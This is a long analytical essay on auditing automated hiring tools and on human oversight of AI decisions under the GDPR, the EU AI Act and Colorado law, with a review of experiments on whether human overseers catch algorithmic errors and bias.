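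US companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, so that reform added a supervisor but left the basic conflict of interest in place. Supervision seems to have helped, as one study found that the board's inspections raised the quality of audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. The evidence for rotation is more mixed. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before, but an auditor who stays also learns how the business works. Supervision may therefore be more useful than rotation for hiring tools, especially while there are so few auditors to rotate (Gerchick and colleagues counted 11).

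### Accreditation and access to data

In every scheme that Raji and colleagues reviewed where a company chose and paid its own outside auditor, the auditor needed some form of accreditation, meaning that a recognised body had vetted it. New York let companies choose and pay their auditors but did not require this vetting. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends formally evaluating algorithm auditors and possibly accrediting them. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence, because licensing reduces the number of practitioners and research has not shown that it reliably improves their work.

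Accrediting auditors requires a standard for good work, and the field has not agreed on one. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam and colleagues (2024), who carry out New York audits themselves, developed criteria that go beyond the required calculation because, they argue, numbers alone do not capture bias. Other auditors deliver only the minimum. An employer that wants a quick certificate can shop around, and a thorough auditor may lose the work to a cheaper one.

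Auditors also have commercial reasons to keep their methods private. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that regulators cannot readily compare the results of different audit firms. They work for Eticas, an audit company, and have published its list of risks and one fully worked example, but the company keeps private most of the thresholds it uses to turn measurements into grades. That is understandable for a business, but it makes Eticas's grades harder to compare with those of other firms.

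Local Law 144 makes employers responsible for getting the audit, but the vendor often holds the scores and knows how the tool works. Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which New York auditors described serious trouble getting the data they needed. Published audits usually do not state how much access the auditor had.

An earlier, voluntary audit of HireVue shows how little an audit can cover when the company sets the terms. The auditor reviewed the documentation for one of HireVue's assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models, and readers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the results. Companies have legitimate secrets, but financial auditors and nursing-home inspectors routinely see confidential records. A company could let an auditor test its AI system through a controlled connection without handing over the model.

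### What the EU's platform audits add

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms handle content and risks, requires a broader kind of audit. Since 2024, the largest platforms and search engines have had to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024) explains that one purpose is to check that a platform applies its own content moderation policies. The auditor has to judge the platform's conduct against a set of legal duties, which requires much more than comparing selection rates.

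Raji and colleagues criticised the draft act for letting an auditor count as independent even when the platform had chosen and paid it. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines the rules that followed. Under these rules, the auditor's independence rests on a check for conflicts of interest. Each platform also has a compliance officer, who may be one of its own senior managers and whose role partly overlaps with the auditor's.

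Few firms have all the skills such an audit requires, so the auditor may subcontract parts of it, such as evaluating an algorithm's design or its risks to fundamental rights. Terzis and colleagues compare this to the audit of a multinational company, where a lead auditor relies on others to check the foreign subsidiaries. Lead auditors find that work hard to supervise, even though it is also accounting and differs only in the country and its tax rules. An accountant would probably find it even harder to supervise a specialist in machine learning.

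If New York broadened its audits to cover accuracy, disability and the employer's whole hiring process, the city would get a fuller picture, but the results would depend more on the auditor's judgement. The auditor's independence and competence would therefore matter more, and the law does little to secure either.

### The case for a narrow audit

Raji and colleagues argue that auditors need precise questions and that "Is there bias?" is not precise enough, which is one reason to defend the law's modest scope. A single calculation is also relatively cheap, and an outsider can check it. Broad mandates can be expensive. One study put the average cost of complying with Sarbanes-Oxley's financial reporting rules at $2.2 million per listed company, which a start-up that sells hiring software could not afford.

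The law also deserves credit as a first attempt. Data & Society thought the city was right to act but wanted sex and race to be a minimum set of categories that lawmakers would later expand. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the city's elected Public Advocate, still presents the law as a "first-in-the-nation" measure. The law has given outsiders new evidence, including many unflattering ratios that employers might have preferred to keep private. Without it, researchers could not have discovered how often demographic data are missing.

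Lawmakers may have reason not to ban tools with low impact ratios. An automatic ban below 0.8 would catch some tools because of one or two people in a small group, and it would give employers a strong motive to look for a dataset that produces a higher ratio. Lawmakers could instead require employers to explain a low ratio or send the audit to the Commission on Human Rights.

The law is a first step that people may mistake for a complete solution. When it took effect, NBC News told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which no audit under the law can do. An applicant who sees favorable results may decide she has no grounds for complaint. The audit's narrow calculation is easier to defend than its omission of the employer's own cutoff, and sometimes of most of the employer's applicants. Including them would make the audit more relevant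 without broadening its scope.

### Recommendations for future audit laws

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which are cheap. The main ones would require:

- employers to submit each audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones
- a standard, machine-readable format that identifies the version of the tool, the date of first use and the period the data cover
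- auditors to calculate results for applicants of unknown sex or race, and to publish bounds
- measures of disparity across the whole range of scores, with an explanation of where the data came from and how the auditor combined them
- more protected groups, such as disabled and older applicants
- better access to the system for auditors
- clear rules for when an auditor may declare that a tool has passed

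They also want penalties that the regulator visibly enforces. When they wrote, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. In December 2025 the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has since gained a new commissioner and a larger budget, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

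The most demanding proposal would require employers to register a valid audit with the regulator before using a tool. Nobody would have to search hundreds of careers pages for audits, and employers could no longer replace last year's results unnoticed. The regulator could also compare the register with vendors' customer lists. But an employer that decided the law did not cover its tool would not register an audit, so the regulator would still need the power and staff to ask companies what software they use.

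## What the law asks of human overseers

Human oversight can change the outcome of a single case, whereas impact assessments and audits usually examine a tool as a whole. Lawmakers have designed this oversight in three ways. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system. Colorado will let people ask for a human review after a decision goes against them.

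### Decisions made by a machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

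In the earlier hiring example, the recruiter opened 50 of 400 applications, so software alone eliminated the woman in 212th place. Article 22 therefore probably applies to her. The insurer could argue that it had to sift applications automatically to hire anyone. The EU's data protection authorities have accepted this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but one recruiter could skim 400 in 20 hours, at three minutes each.

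An organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, but the authorities' guidance does not count a "token gesture" as human oversight. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But someone can have both and still accept whatever the software recommends.

The person making the final decision may also have little left to decide. The Court of Justice considered this problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led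 to refusal almost every time. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency would owe borrowers nothing because it made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The ruling leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores is probably covered, but one that refuses 60% after reading their bank statements may not be. Outsiders would need the lender's figures to tell these cases apart.

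The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now fully automate significant decisions on almost any legal basis in data protection law, including legitimate interests. It must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A British insurer could therefore let software reject an application without showing that this was necessary. This saves organisations from paying people to approve decisions they barely look at, but a person might read the application only if the applicant asks.

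Canada's directive for federal departments requires a person to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels, but it does not specify how much of the file that person must read.

### Article 14, duty by duty

The AI Act generally does not require a person to approve each decision. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

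- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies. A caseworker might need to know that a benefits tool is unreliable for self-employed people.
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends.
- interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that a claim has an 80% chance of being invalid, or that it looks more suspicious than 80% of other claims.
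- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- stop the system, with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but not the opposite error of distrusting its good advice. Providers may therefore prefer designs that encourage too many overrides, which would hurt claimants when a caseworker reverses a correct approval.

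Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The act's preamble allows the system's operator to be one of them. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are among the most likely users of such systems, but EU or national lawmakers can exempt them from the two-person requirement if they consider it disproportionate.

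### Designing for oversight and staffing it

The provider designs the system and writes the instructions, and the deployer supplies the people who oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer remains free to organise its own staff and resources.

Neither article imposes a duty on the overseer personally, although her employer may still discipline her for a mistake. Corrêa and colleagues call her "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain" and worry that she will carry too much of the burden. They also object that the provider chooses the technical measures without knowing the conditions in which people will use the system. They want providers and deployers to work out the measures together before first use, which the act does not expressly require.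 Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn from deployers then, but the systems are already affecting people by that time.

The provider may not fully understand the system either. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to develop a compliance checklist for hiring tools built on another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, they warn that the model's supplier may withhold technical information the provider needs, and that the deployer may then struggle to oversee the tool.

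Automation bias shows how poorly the split between provider and deployer duties can fit the problem. The act mentions it only among the provider's duties. A provider can put a warning on the screen, or hide the recommendation until the caseworker has recorded her own view. But it cannot control how tired she is, how many files she must close or how her manager reacts to overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as making deployers responsible for raising awareness of the bias where they control its causes. They also fear that providers will treat their own duty as a notification requirement and just add a paragraph to the manual.

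Neither the provider nor the deployer has to prove that the overseer catches errors. The provider must assess in its technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs. The deployer can offer a job description and a training certificate as evidence. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, notes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the act requires a capability, but a regulator can observe only the procedure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An agency could test oversight by adding files with known errors to a caseworker's queue, as airports do when they show baggage screeners images of fake weapons.

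Laux and Ruschemeier think the word "effectively" in Article 14 already requires measures that work. Even so, a regulator would find a breach hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows automation bias, since the overseer may have considered the case and judged it wrongly. Experts would probably have to examine her working conditions and check many decisions for signs of inattention, such as time stamps a few seconds apart.

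One can also reasonably object to requiring overseers to catch a set share of errors, because people may disagree about what an error is. Suppose a hiring tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% threshold the provider set for itself. The overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. The objection is weaker for factual errors, such as a payslip filed under the wrong claimant's name.

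### A human review on request

From 1 January 2027, a person in Colorado can request a human review if AI materially influenced a decision that went against them. The Colorado General Assembly requires that the reviewer have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output.

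The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would add more safeguards. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Managers could not steer the reviewer, and automated decision-making technology could not assist. The company would have to reply within 45 days, give reasons specific to the evidence, and record who reviewed the case, when, and what evidence the reviewer had.

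The department revised the draft in October, so the final rules may differ. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies would get the final text only shortly before it took effect. The department had said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

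Companies must offer a review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The August draft would require weighing the harm and whether it can be reversed against the cost, the company's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. The company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. The draft would presume a review reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, such as housing, but this would probably not help a rejected job applicant.

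A reviewer may also check the software instead of the person's case. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was below the cutoff. The reviewer then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the act's requirement to consider primary evidence. The customer can have wrong data corrected, but the act does not require companies to correct scores or predictions.

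The act treats insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business, and it exempts many health-care organisations from most of its duties. Neither exemption covers employment decisions, so the insurer would still have to offer a review to the applicant ranked 212th.

An employer might also avoid the duty by claiming that its recruiters make their own judgments. The law-firm blog Byte Back (2026) describes two tests that the attorney general proposed for deciding when a tool's output is too minor to count. Both take into account how independently the person judged the case, and companies will probably find the second easier to use, according to the blog. If the recruiter analysed other evidence, had the authority to decide and gave the score much less weight, the act might not apply and the applicant could not demand a review.

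California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). People can opt out of the use of covered technology for significant decisions, but a company generally doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

### Six minutes per file

Suppose a welfare agency buys software that recommends whether to grant housing benefit. A caseworker makes the final decision on 70 files in a seven-hour day, so she has six minutes for each, but reading a full file takes 20. She has had one day of training. She can override any recommendation but must write half a page to explain why, and she overrides about one in a hundred.

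The table assumes that all these laws apply to the agency and that the AI Act's high-risk duties have begun.

| Rule | Who must comply | Does this arrangement comply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22: no decision by machine alone without an exception | Agency | Doubtful, because she has the power to change decisions but may rarely consider using it |
| AI Act, Article 14: she can understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Provider | Probably, if the instructions are clear and the controls work |
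| AI Act, Article 14: she can stay aware of automation bias | Provider | Arguable, if all she gets is a warning |
| AI Act, Article 26: competence, training and authority | Agency | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 26: necessary support | Agency | Doubtful, if support includes enough time |
| Canada, two higher levels: a person makes the final decision | Agency | Yes |
| Colorado: meaningful review on request | Agency | Not if the reviewer also gets only six minutes for a 20-minute file |

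These rules bind organisations, so the caseworker has not broken any of them. None of them sets a minimum time per file. The agency's best defence is that six minutes is an average. She could spend two minutes on each of 55 easy files and 20 minutes on each of the other 15, and finish on time. But this works only if she can recognise a difficult file in two minutes. If the software picks out the difficult files for her, she is relying on it for that judgement too.

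Her low override rate doesn't show whether her involvement is nominal, since the software may be right 99% of the time. The agency would have to recheck a sample of files in full to find out. If it is nominal, Article 22 would apply, and the agency would probably need a national law that authorised automated decisions and protected claimants.

### Agents that act in many steps

Much of this wording assumes that a system produces an output and a person then considers it. That assumption suits AI agents less well, because they pursue a goal through a series of actions. Suppose the agency replaces its software with an agent that reads each claim, checks tax records, emails the landlord and asks the claimant for missing documents. A claimant doesn't reply, so the agent marks her as uncooperative and recommends refusal. The caseworker can override the recommendation, but she can't unsend the email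 to the landlord. She may also not notice that the agent sent the document request to the claimant's old address.

Article 14 is flexible enough to cover some of this. Oversight must match the system's autonomy, and the duties to monitor and stop the system apply even when there is no final output. A provider could make the agent ask for approval before any irreversible step. But if the agent asked for 12 approvals per file, the caseworker would have 30 seconds for each. Stopping the agent halfway could also leave a claimant without a payment, so the provider would have to work out how to stop it safely.

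Under *SCHUFA*, the label "uncooperative" might itself be an automated decision if the caseworker draws strongly on it. But the facts of that case were quite different, because one company produced the score and another used it.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between reviewing individual outputs as they appear and systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over time and redesign the system. Systemic oversight may suit AI agents better. If the share of claimants marked uncooperative rose from 3% to 9% in a month, a supervisor could spot the change without reading every message. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how a system operates, which could include checks like this. Such checks might come too late for the first claimants affected, who would still need someone to look at their cases.

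Colorado's draft ban on automated help would keep an AI agent from recommending the result of a human review. But the Colorado General Assembly's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. An agency might therefore be able to have an AI agent summarise the file for the reviewer. If the summary left out the old address, the reviewer would probably confirm the refusal.

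## Whether human overseers catch errors and discrimination

The laws covered so far give a person the power to override an AI system, but none requires proof that the person will use that power well. Researchers have tested human oversight in two ways. Some compare people who get an AI's advice with people who decide alone, to find out whether the tool helps the staff. Others compare people who get the advice with the AI deciding alone, to find out whether the staff correct the tool. Oversight laws are based on the assumption that the staff correct the tool. This is harder to test outside a laboratory, because few agencies would let software decide people's cases unsupervised for a study.

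### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. It first recruited 528 members of the public to play the applicants. To imitate a job, these people added up rows of four numbers for five minutes. To imitate a loan, they decided how much they would repay out of 300 points if a banker lent them 100.

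The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" AI used the same details except gender and nationality. Leaving these out reduced accuracy in the hiring task from 91% to about 85%. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. The researchers told them which AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants could ignore the grades, and they earned more if the people they chose did more sums or repaid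 more.

Without AI, the professionals slightly preferred women, choosing them over otherwise equal men about 54% of the time. They also preferred applicants from their own country. Germans chose an Italian over an otherwise equal German an estimated 44% of the time, while Italians did so an estimated 51% of the time.

The AI's advice had little influence. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The table compares how the applicants they chose performed with how the AI's recommended applicants would have performed.

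| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid, applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums, applicants the hiring staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and access to an AI did not improve their results. However, the AI's lead is probably inflated because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 people.

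The advice still affected who got chosen. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German participants still preferred Germans. The software's inputs excluded nationality, but participants could still see it on the screen, and it continued to influence their decisions. With the generic AI, participants chose Italians less often. Its effect on women is less clear. According to the summary, it turned the preference for women into a bias against them, but in the detailed results this reversal appears only among male participants.

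The professionals' own preferences mattered about equally in all three groups. The experiment therefore found no sign that AI helped biased employers discriminate more precisely, which some economists worry could happen even when the AI is unbiased. They reason that an employer who prefers men but judges ability badly will sometimes hire a woman because he overestimates her, and accurate scores would prevent that mistake.

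*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, attributes the results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than to automation bias. The EU Policy Lab's short public summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), stresses that overseers are just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it is fair. That is accurate, but it may give the impression that overseers usually followed the AI, when they mostly ignored both the fair AI and the discriminatory one. The problem is that they did not ignore the discriminatory AI more than the fair one.

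### Small stakes and six facts per applicant

These percentages may not hold in a real personnel department. Hiring professionals earned an average of €6.00 for their choices, and bankers earned €4.40. Participants had no CV to read, no colleague to ask and no reason to fear a complaint. They knew six facts about each applicant, and the generic AI used all six, so they had almost no chance to notice something it had missed.

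The payments also gave participants a reason to follow the generic AI, which discriminated but predicted more accurately. This conflict is realistic, since an employer may also profit from a biased but accurate tool, but it means the experiment did not test people whose job was to prevent discrimination.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals doubted that an AI could grade an interview and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. They also said they would follow their company's instructions even if they noticed a recommendation favoured certain people. An overseer who does this will not correct a bias her employer wants or tolerates, however well she understands the software.

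Participants' self-reports were also unreliable. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it, and users of the fair AI rated it no fairer than users of the generic AI rated theirs. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether they review recommendations critically may therefore learn little from the answers.

### Social workers with a risk score

A field experiment in child protection had a much better result. For *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) worked with an agency in a US county where teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss reports of abuse or neglect. For each report, the team has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the family, and they send one in about 30% of cases.

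For randomly selected families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The software calculated the score from past records that the workers could already see. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions and could ignore it.

In a sample of 4,681, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The agency investigated the same share of families in both groups, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information the software lacked, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

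Gaps in harm by children's race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but these reductions were not statistically significant. The result for Black children is especially uncertain because they made up only 4% of the sample. Teams with the tool investigated Black children with low scores less often, with no detectable increase in harm.

The experiment provides strong evidence that the tool helped the staff. It provides weaker evidence that staff using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, because the agency could not legally or practically let the software make the decisions. Grimon and Mills instead simulated that option and concluded that the teams with the score would probably have outperformed the software on both child safety and equity.

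A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, came closer to a direct test when it caused a similar tool at the child protection agency to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites this evaluation as an exception to mostly discouraging research.

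### Judges who override the score

Many American courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and describe the two kinds of prediction as follows:

software's prediction = *f*(*X*)

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

*X* is the recorded facts, such as age and criminal record. *U* is information that only the judge has, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The judge can do better than the software if *U* improves her decisions more than *ε* worsens them, but she may also use the recorded facts less consistently than the software.

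The risk scores given to judges are often wrong, so there are many errors to catch. Researchers often measure how well the scores predict outcomes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and one review found values of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. Judges frequently override the scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse.

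Human oversight is hard to evaluate partly because nobody can observe the outcome of every decision. If the software recommends releasing a defendant and the judge keeps him in jail, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime. Researchers have to estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use relevant private information more and overreact less to striking events.

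Overrides can also introduce discrimination. According to studies that Green cites, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A court that counted overrides as proof of independent judgement would have rated these judges highly despite the unequal treatment.

### Information, time, feedback and incentives

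Access to information that the software lacked seems to explain much of the difference between these results. The social workers could discuss a family's current situation, which the software did not take into account, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no extra information. But the social workers also had colleagues, experience with similar cases and a simple tool whose inputs they knew. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so the explanation is tentative.

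Extra information helps only people who have time to consider it. The caseworker in the previous section had six minutes for a file that takes 20 minutes to read, so she might never reach the page that contradicts the software. The child protection teams were also short of time, but the score seems to have saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more time for the new allegation.

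Overseers get little feedback on their decisions in most high-risk uses of AI. A recruiter sees how the people she hires perform, but never finds out how the people she rejected would have done. If she rejects good applicants because their scores are low, she won't discover the mistake in her daily work. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed also complained about the lack of feedback.

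Incentives can discourage an overseer from acting on what she notices. If she has to write half a page to override the software but nothing to accept its recommendation, she may override it only in extreme cases. A judge may worry more about releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime than about jailing someone who would not have, because only the first mistake can end up in the newspapers.

None of these conditions guarantees good oversight. In a study that Green cites, police officers in London could compare the faces that a live facial recognition system matched, yet they judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

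### Losing the skill to oversee

Automation may also weaken the skills that overseers need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation buys a system because it does a task better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the system's work. The staff now get less practice at the task, and judging whether the system's prediction is wrong can be harder than making their own.

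Some of the clearest evidence comes from a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres or among the patients may explain some of the drop.

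If caseworkers lose skill in the same way, a test of oversight in a tool's first month will overstate how well oversight works over time. The first overseers learned by assessing claims themselves, but their successors may only ever have checked the software's recommendations. An agency could have staff decide some cases without the software to maintain their skills, but it would lose some of the time the software was supposed to save.

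### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Green thinks poor implementation is only part of the problem. He collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Ten of the 14 that emphasise discretion concern controversial American tools for criminal justice and child protection, so the sample does not represent AI law as a whole.

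He first argues that people cannot do the job these policies give them. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Staff with real discretion often override the software when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

To make oversight "meaningful," policymakers call for explanations of a system's output so that overseers can understand the system, but these explanations may not help overseers catch errors. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and in another, people had more trouble noticing a model's errors when the model was more transparent.

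Green concludes from this that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consider the scores if they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use a score that may not change any.

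Human oversight can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use and sell the system.

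The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term also fits the benefits caseworker. If she approves a wrong refusal, her name is on the decision, even though her managers set the six-minute limit and bought the software.

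Better overseers would address only some of Green's concerns. Even if a reviewer caught every false match by a facial recognition system, the police would still be scanning everyone's face. Catching those errors might even make it harder to argue that the police should not use the system at all.

### How well the argument holds up

The field results contradict a strong version of Green's claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The child protection teams made better decisions with a score than without one, staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores, and a minority of judges beat the algorithm. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result, but his claim relies heavily on laboratory and online experiments. Grimon and Mills doubt that results from such experiments apply to complex decisions in social policy.

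Human oversight works well in some places, but lawmakers cannot assume it will work everywhere, and neither an agency nor a regulator can tell from a job description whether it is working. This weakens the case for rules that accept a person's presence as a safeguard.

There is less evidence for Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. Courts, vendors and agencies do use human oversight to defend these systems. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". But Green does not show how many agencies would have rejected a system if they could not promise human review. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell whether oversight rules make bad systems more common or just easier to defend.

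Some laws avoid part of the problem. Green studied the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in 2021. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the final act, a provider that adds a human reviewer must still meet the other duties for high-risk systems, so his criticism applies more to Article 22 of the GDPR.

Even where oversight works fairly well, human overseers can be blamed for the errors they miss. A caseworker who catches 90% of the errors can still be blamed for the other 10%, even under a law that places the duties on her employer.

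### Written justification and public approval

Green proposes that before using a system, a government agency should have to justify it in writing and then get approval from the public or an elected body. He does not want to remove the human and leave decisions to the software.

In its justification, the agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable in principle. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency could rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, and the agency should add the algorithm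 only if research shows that it helps them.

An agency that relied on human oversight would also have to show that the oversight works. Developers would first test the tool with ordinary people in a laboratory, to find problems cheaply, and then with the professionals who would use it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring its use, for example by checking whether staff override the tool more often for one racial group than another.

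As an example of such approval, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's permission to use it. US federal agencies could publish their plans, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do for new regulations.

The child protection experiment supports Green's proposal, even though it weakens the argument behind it. Because the decision needed a lot of judgement, Green would have kept people in charge and required evidence that the score helped them. The experiment provided that evidence. Without it, nobody could have known that this tool reduced injuries, while many of the scores used in courts made little difference.

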